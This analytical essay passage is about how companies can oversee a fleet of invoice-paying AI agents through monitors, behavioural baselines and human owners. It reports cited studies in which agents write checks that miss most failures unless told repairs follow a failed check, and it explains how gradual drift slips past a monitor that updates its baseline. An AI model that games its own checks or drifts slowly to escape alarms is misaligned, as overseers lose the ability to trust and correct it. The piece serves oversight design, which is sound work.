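Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, measured the size of the effect. They ran 50 agents on a simulated social network, each with a fixed written persona and a memory that it wrote itself. They also created an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and paired it with ordinary agents. In twenty such pairings, they swapped either the personas or the memories and gave the agents personality tests. Either swap moved an agent about 60% of the way towards the other's behaviour, and memory had a slightly larger effect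 than persona. When they swapped two agents' memories and conversation records and restarted the network, each agent behaved like the other from its next turn.

Those agents had no work to do, and all twenty pairings used the same extreme character. Paying invoices leaves less room for personality, so memory may change an invoice agent much less. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), a longer study of real agents, reports that six agents became distinct individuals over about twelve weeks on the open internet. But memory was only one possible cause, because the six ran on different models and the researchers kept changing the software around them.

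The company can decide how far its agents diverge. If it erased their memories every week, a reviewer who knew one agent would again know nearly all of them, but the note about the small local supplier would be lost too. Adapting to a branch makes an agent more useful there, but it also means people learn less about that agent by studying the others.

As a compromise, overseers could measure which agents have diverged. If 900 still behave much alike, overseers need individual contact with only the other 100. Reading every session from those 100 would take about eight full-time reviewers, compared with 83 for the whole fleet.

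### Monitors with a long history

The claim that monitors cannot hold an operator's knowledge of an agent looks weakest when a monitor has the agent's entire history. Security departments already use similar monitors for staff and software accounts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a system that keeps a separate baseline for each person or program in 16 categories. The system raises an alert when an account does something new, such as sending data to an unfamiliar destination, or when its volume of activity is far from its average. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a "behavioural fingerprint" for each AI agent. The example fingerprint, which covers 30 days of a trading agent's work, includes the agent's response time, its 3% refusal rate and its average trade of $5,000.

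A fingerprint for the invoice agent could include how many invoices it sets aside each week. But a signal that helps one operator may be of little use across a fleet. Suppose each agent sets aside invoices at random, averaging 3.5 a week. A normal agent will then set aside none in about 3% of weeks. A bookkeeper with one agent would see this once or twice a year and could easily look into it. The company would see it in about 30 agents every week, nearly all of them working normally.

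Rare failures make this worse. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) conclude in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that a monitor should rank runs for people to review, not replace the review. In the invoice fleet, a reviewer could start with agents that departed from several parts of their baseline at once.

A departure from the baseline also doesn't mean anything is wrong. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs for five kinds of task, including playing arcade games, running a simulated online service and compiling daily reports. The researchers then changed the conditions, for example by delaying information or altering what an action did. They counted a program as failing if it kept less than half its original score.

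One of their monitors learned what was normal from 20 runs of each program. In three of the five kinds of task, it missed at most 18% of the failures, but it also raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of cases when a program was coping with the change. It detected differences but often couldn't distinguish those that mattered from those that didn't, which is the judgement a bookkeeper makes after a week with no exceptions. In the report-writing task, it missed 61% of failures because the changes affected details it didn't record.

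In the three tasks where the monitor did well, a much simpler rule did about as well. The rule raised an alarm when a program's successes fell below half their usual number. It missed 7% to 9% of failures and raised an alarm in at most 11% of the cases where the program had not failed. This favours watching results over watching behaviour if the results are known quickly, but a payment to the wrong account may be counted as a success for weeks.

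### Telling a monitor what to compare

A monitor also needs instructions for using the history it has. Xu tested whether AI monitors could detect if an assistant had given a customer that customer's own data or somebody else's. Monitors that had to compare the answer with an imagined second run scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Monitors that had the correct value on file, but no instruction to compare it with the answer, averaged 68%. All six models scored 100% when they had both the value and the instruction.

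By analogy, a monitor could catch the late payment to the small supplier if it had the supplier's preferred date on file and a rule for checking payments against it. Someone who knows the supplier's preference would have to enter that date.

The monitor's purpose matters too. The programs in Cao and colleagues' study also contained checks written by the agents. In one arcade game, the checks written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex missed 69% of failures. When the researchers told Codex that it would be called back to make repairs only if a check failed, its new checks missed 6%. Three other models were told the same thing and still missed at least 84%.

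An agent's history also becomes too long to read in full. If an invoice session produced as much text as a typical coding session, six months of one agent's work would come to about 26 million words. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) therefore proposes a monitor that ranks fragments from many sessions and keeps only the most informative. It is meant to catch attackers who spread one attack over many conversations, and might also catch an invoice paid in two halves. But the monitor has to select fragments before anyone knows which will matter. A bookkeeper who hears that a supplier is moving premises likewise can't know whether that will matter later.

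Some monitors also check actions against the user's goal. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) presents one that looks for actions that are permitted and harmless in themselves but don't serve that goal, and corrects them before they take effect. To test such monitors, the researchers had people label 2,264 actions. Such a monitor could stop an invoice agent from reorganising the mailbox, but somebody would have to tell it when the bookkeeper likes to pay a supplier.

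Anthropic found that a monitor needs the user's own words to judge even ordinary commands. While developing the automated check for Claude Code, Anthropic tried a version that received only the agent's commands. It let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Companies can also give the finished check a description of the systems they trust and the actions they forbid.

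Giving software more personal context has its own risks. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) tested agents that read a user's inbox and profile before recommending choices such as purchases. It found that this access could work against the user, even when the agent was instructed to act in the user's best interest. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists the theft of private conversations from an agent's memory among known failures. A monitor that held everything 1,000 bookkeepers knew about their suppliers would be an attractive target for such theft.

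### Who checks the baseline

Like an operator, a monitor can come to treat mistakes as normal. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) defines drift as the gradual decline of an agent's behaviour and decisions over many interactions. Its figures for how quickly agents drift come from simulations, so they are weak evidence about real agents. The paper proposes using the first 20 interactions as a baseline, which for the invoice agent would be the first working day. If the agent put delivery costs in the wrong account that day, the error would become part of the baseline.

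The monitor could instead update its baseline as the agent works, but then a slow change may never trigger an alarm. Suppose an agent normally pays two invoices a week without a matching order, and the number rises by one every week. The monitor raises an alarm when the count is five above the baseline. If the baseline stays at two, the alarm comes after five weeks. If the baseline is the average of the previous four weeks, the count is never more than 2.5 above it, so the monitor raises no alarm even when the agent pays 50 such invoices a week.

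Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, produced this effect in a simulation. The simulated agent gradually reduced its use of safe tools from 75% of its actions to 15%, without using a forbidden one. Software that checked each action against fixed rules found no violations. A monitor that compared the agent with its own history registered a growing difference at first, but the difference then shrank by about 30% within 40 steps because the new behaviour had become part of the history. A monitor with a fixed baseline did not adapt, though it took about 200 steps from the start of the change to reach its alarm threshold. Fernandez used only simulated and scripted agents. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes the same weakness in network security, where odd behaviour that lasts long enough comes to be treated as normal.

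A fixed baseline goes out of date when the work changes for good reasons. If the branch takes on a supplier that never uses order numbers, the alarm will go off every week until somebody resets it, and that person has to know the supplier is genuine. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists as an open question the closely related problem of distinguishing what an agent has legitimately learned from beliefs an attacker has planted.

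Changing the model makes a monitor's baseline obsolete, much as it does an operator's. When Dubey took a monitor fitted to one model and used it on a different model doing the same task, the monitor was barely better than chance at ranking failed runs above healthy ones, and it flagged 75% of the healthy runs. Once Dubey fitted it to the new model, it ranked a failed run above a healthy one about 88% of the time. The fitting took less than two seconds of computing, far less time than an operator needs to learn how a new model behaves, but somebody first has to establish which runs were healthy.

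The company could compare one agent's usual behaviour with that of the other 999. If that agent wrongly records delivery costs in a different account from the rest, the error will stand out. But an agent that pays one small supplier early as a kindness will stand out too, and the comparison cannot show which difference is a mistake.

A person at the branch could settle both cases quickly if the monitor described the baseline in plain language. It might report that the agent holds back three or four invoices a week, books delivery costs to a certain account and pays one supplier two weeks early. People often recognise a mistake they wouldn't have thought to mention, so showing them such a list may reveal more than asking them to write down what they want. Spending an hour on each agent's list every three months would take 4,000 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs.

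The monitor can keep count of an agent's habits better than any operator, but it can replace the operator's familiarity only if someone who knows the branch confirms which habits are right. If nobody at the branch deals with suppliers any more, the company can still hold the meeting, but no one there will know the answers.

### Ways to keep some familiarity

A company that needs some people with first-hand knowledge has to pay for the time they spend acquiring it. The table compares four ways they could acquire it in the case of the 1,000 invoice agents. The costs are calculated, not measured in a trial.

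| Design | What it preserves | What it loses | Staff time per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each owner has 12 agents and reads a tenth of their sessions | Baselines, past errors and, if the owner works at the branch, unwritten wants | Rare mistakes, and the view across the fleet | 333 hours |
| Someone reads a full week of each agent's work every quarter | A detailed picture of each agent's habits | Continuity between readings, and most unwritten wants | 256 hours |
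| Owners change every year, with two weeks of overlap | Much of the old owner's knowledge, plus a fresh view | Knowledge that takes more than a year to build | 13 hours on top of ownership |
| Agents ask the branch when unsure, in 2% of sessions | Access to unwritten wants at the moment they matter | Any mistake the agent makes confidently | 33 hours |

**Small groups.** An owner with 12 agents would spend about four hours a week reading 120 of their sessions. That is enough contact to get to know the agents, which being listed as their owner in a register does not provide. It works best if the owner also deals with the suppliers, because the sessions show what an agent does but not what the branch wanted. Two or three people could also share a larger group, like the small teams in the Indian bank experiment, though that experiment involved calls to borrowers, not the supervision of agents.

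**Full reading.** Reading everything one agent does for a week is an inefficient way to find faults. If an agent develops a fault just after its turn, nobody will read its work again for nearly three months. Spending the same 256 hours on randomly chosen sessions would cover about 7,700 a week. If one agent got 20 of its 100 invoices wrong, the random sample would have about an 80% chance each week of including at least one of the wrong invoices. Full reading is better for training, because a reviewer who has followed a few agents closely is more likely to understand a strange session in a sample. The company could get much of this benefit by having reviewers read a full week's work from ten agents each quarter, which would take 33 hours in total.

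**Rotation with overlap.** Studies of loan officers and auditors suggest that people are more candid when they expect a successor, and handover research suggests that both people should go through the work together. None of these studies involved AI agents. In the first week of the overlap, the old and new owners could review the same sessions separately, then compare what they flagged. Anything only the old owner flagged is knowledge the new one still lacks, while anything only the new owner flagged may be a mistake the old one had stopped noticing. Yearly rotation may be too frequent if suppliers' habits take more than a year to learn.

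An agent that asks the bookkeeper about a doubtful payment doesn't need a record of every preference in advance. If agents asked questions in 2% of sessions, each branch would get about two a week. Sending all 2,000 questions to a central team would save the branches' time but lose most of the benefit, because the team would have to guess the answers.

Agents also tend to ask minor questions as urgently as serious ones. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compared them to children, for whom "it's an emergency that my juice box is opened". Foster counts human attention, along with money and computing time, among the limited resources that an agent has to decide how to use. An invoice agent could save its minor questions for a daily message and interrupt only when money is about to leave for a new account.

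Somebody also has to be available to answer the agent. When Claude Code runs without a person to ask, Anthropic's automated check ends the run after repeatedly blocking actions. An invoice agent could similarly hold the payment until someone replies. A delay of a day or two is safe, but if the branch never replies, its suppliers will go unpaid.

A company could combine the designs in far fewer hours than the table suggests. Suppose monitors show that 100 of the 1,000 agents have diverged from the rest. The company could give those 100 to eight or nine owners, who would spend 33 hours a week between them reading a tenth of the sessions. It could cover the other 900 with shared samples and send every agent's questions to its own branch. The owners' reading and the agents' questions would together take about 66 hours a week, plus the time for the samples.

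This arrangement would still miss an agent that should have acted differently from the others but didn't. If an agent has always paid the small supplier on the due date, like every other agent in the fleet, no monitor will flag it. If it is also confident that the due date is right, it will not ask. The company would discover the mistake only if someone at the branch knew the supplier and looked at the payment.
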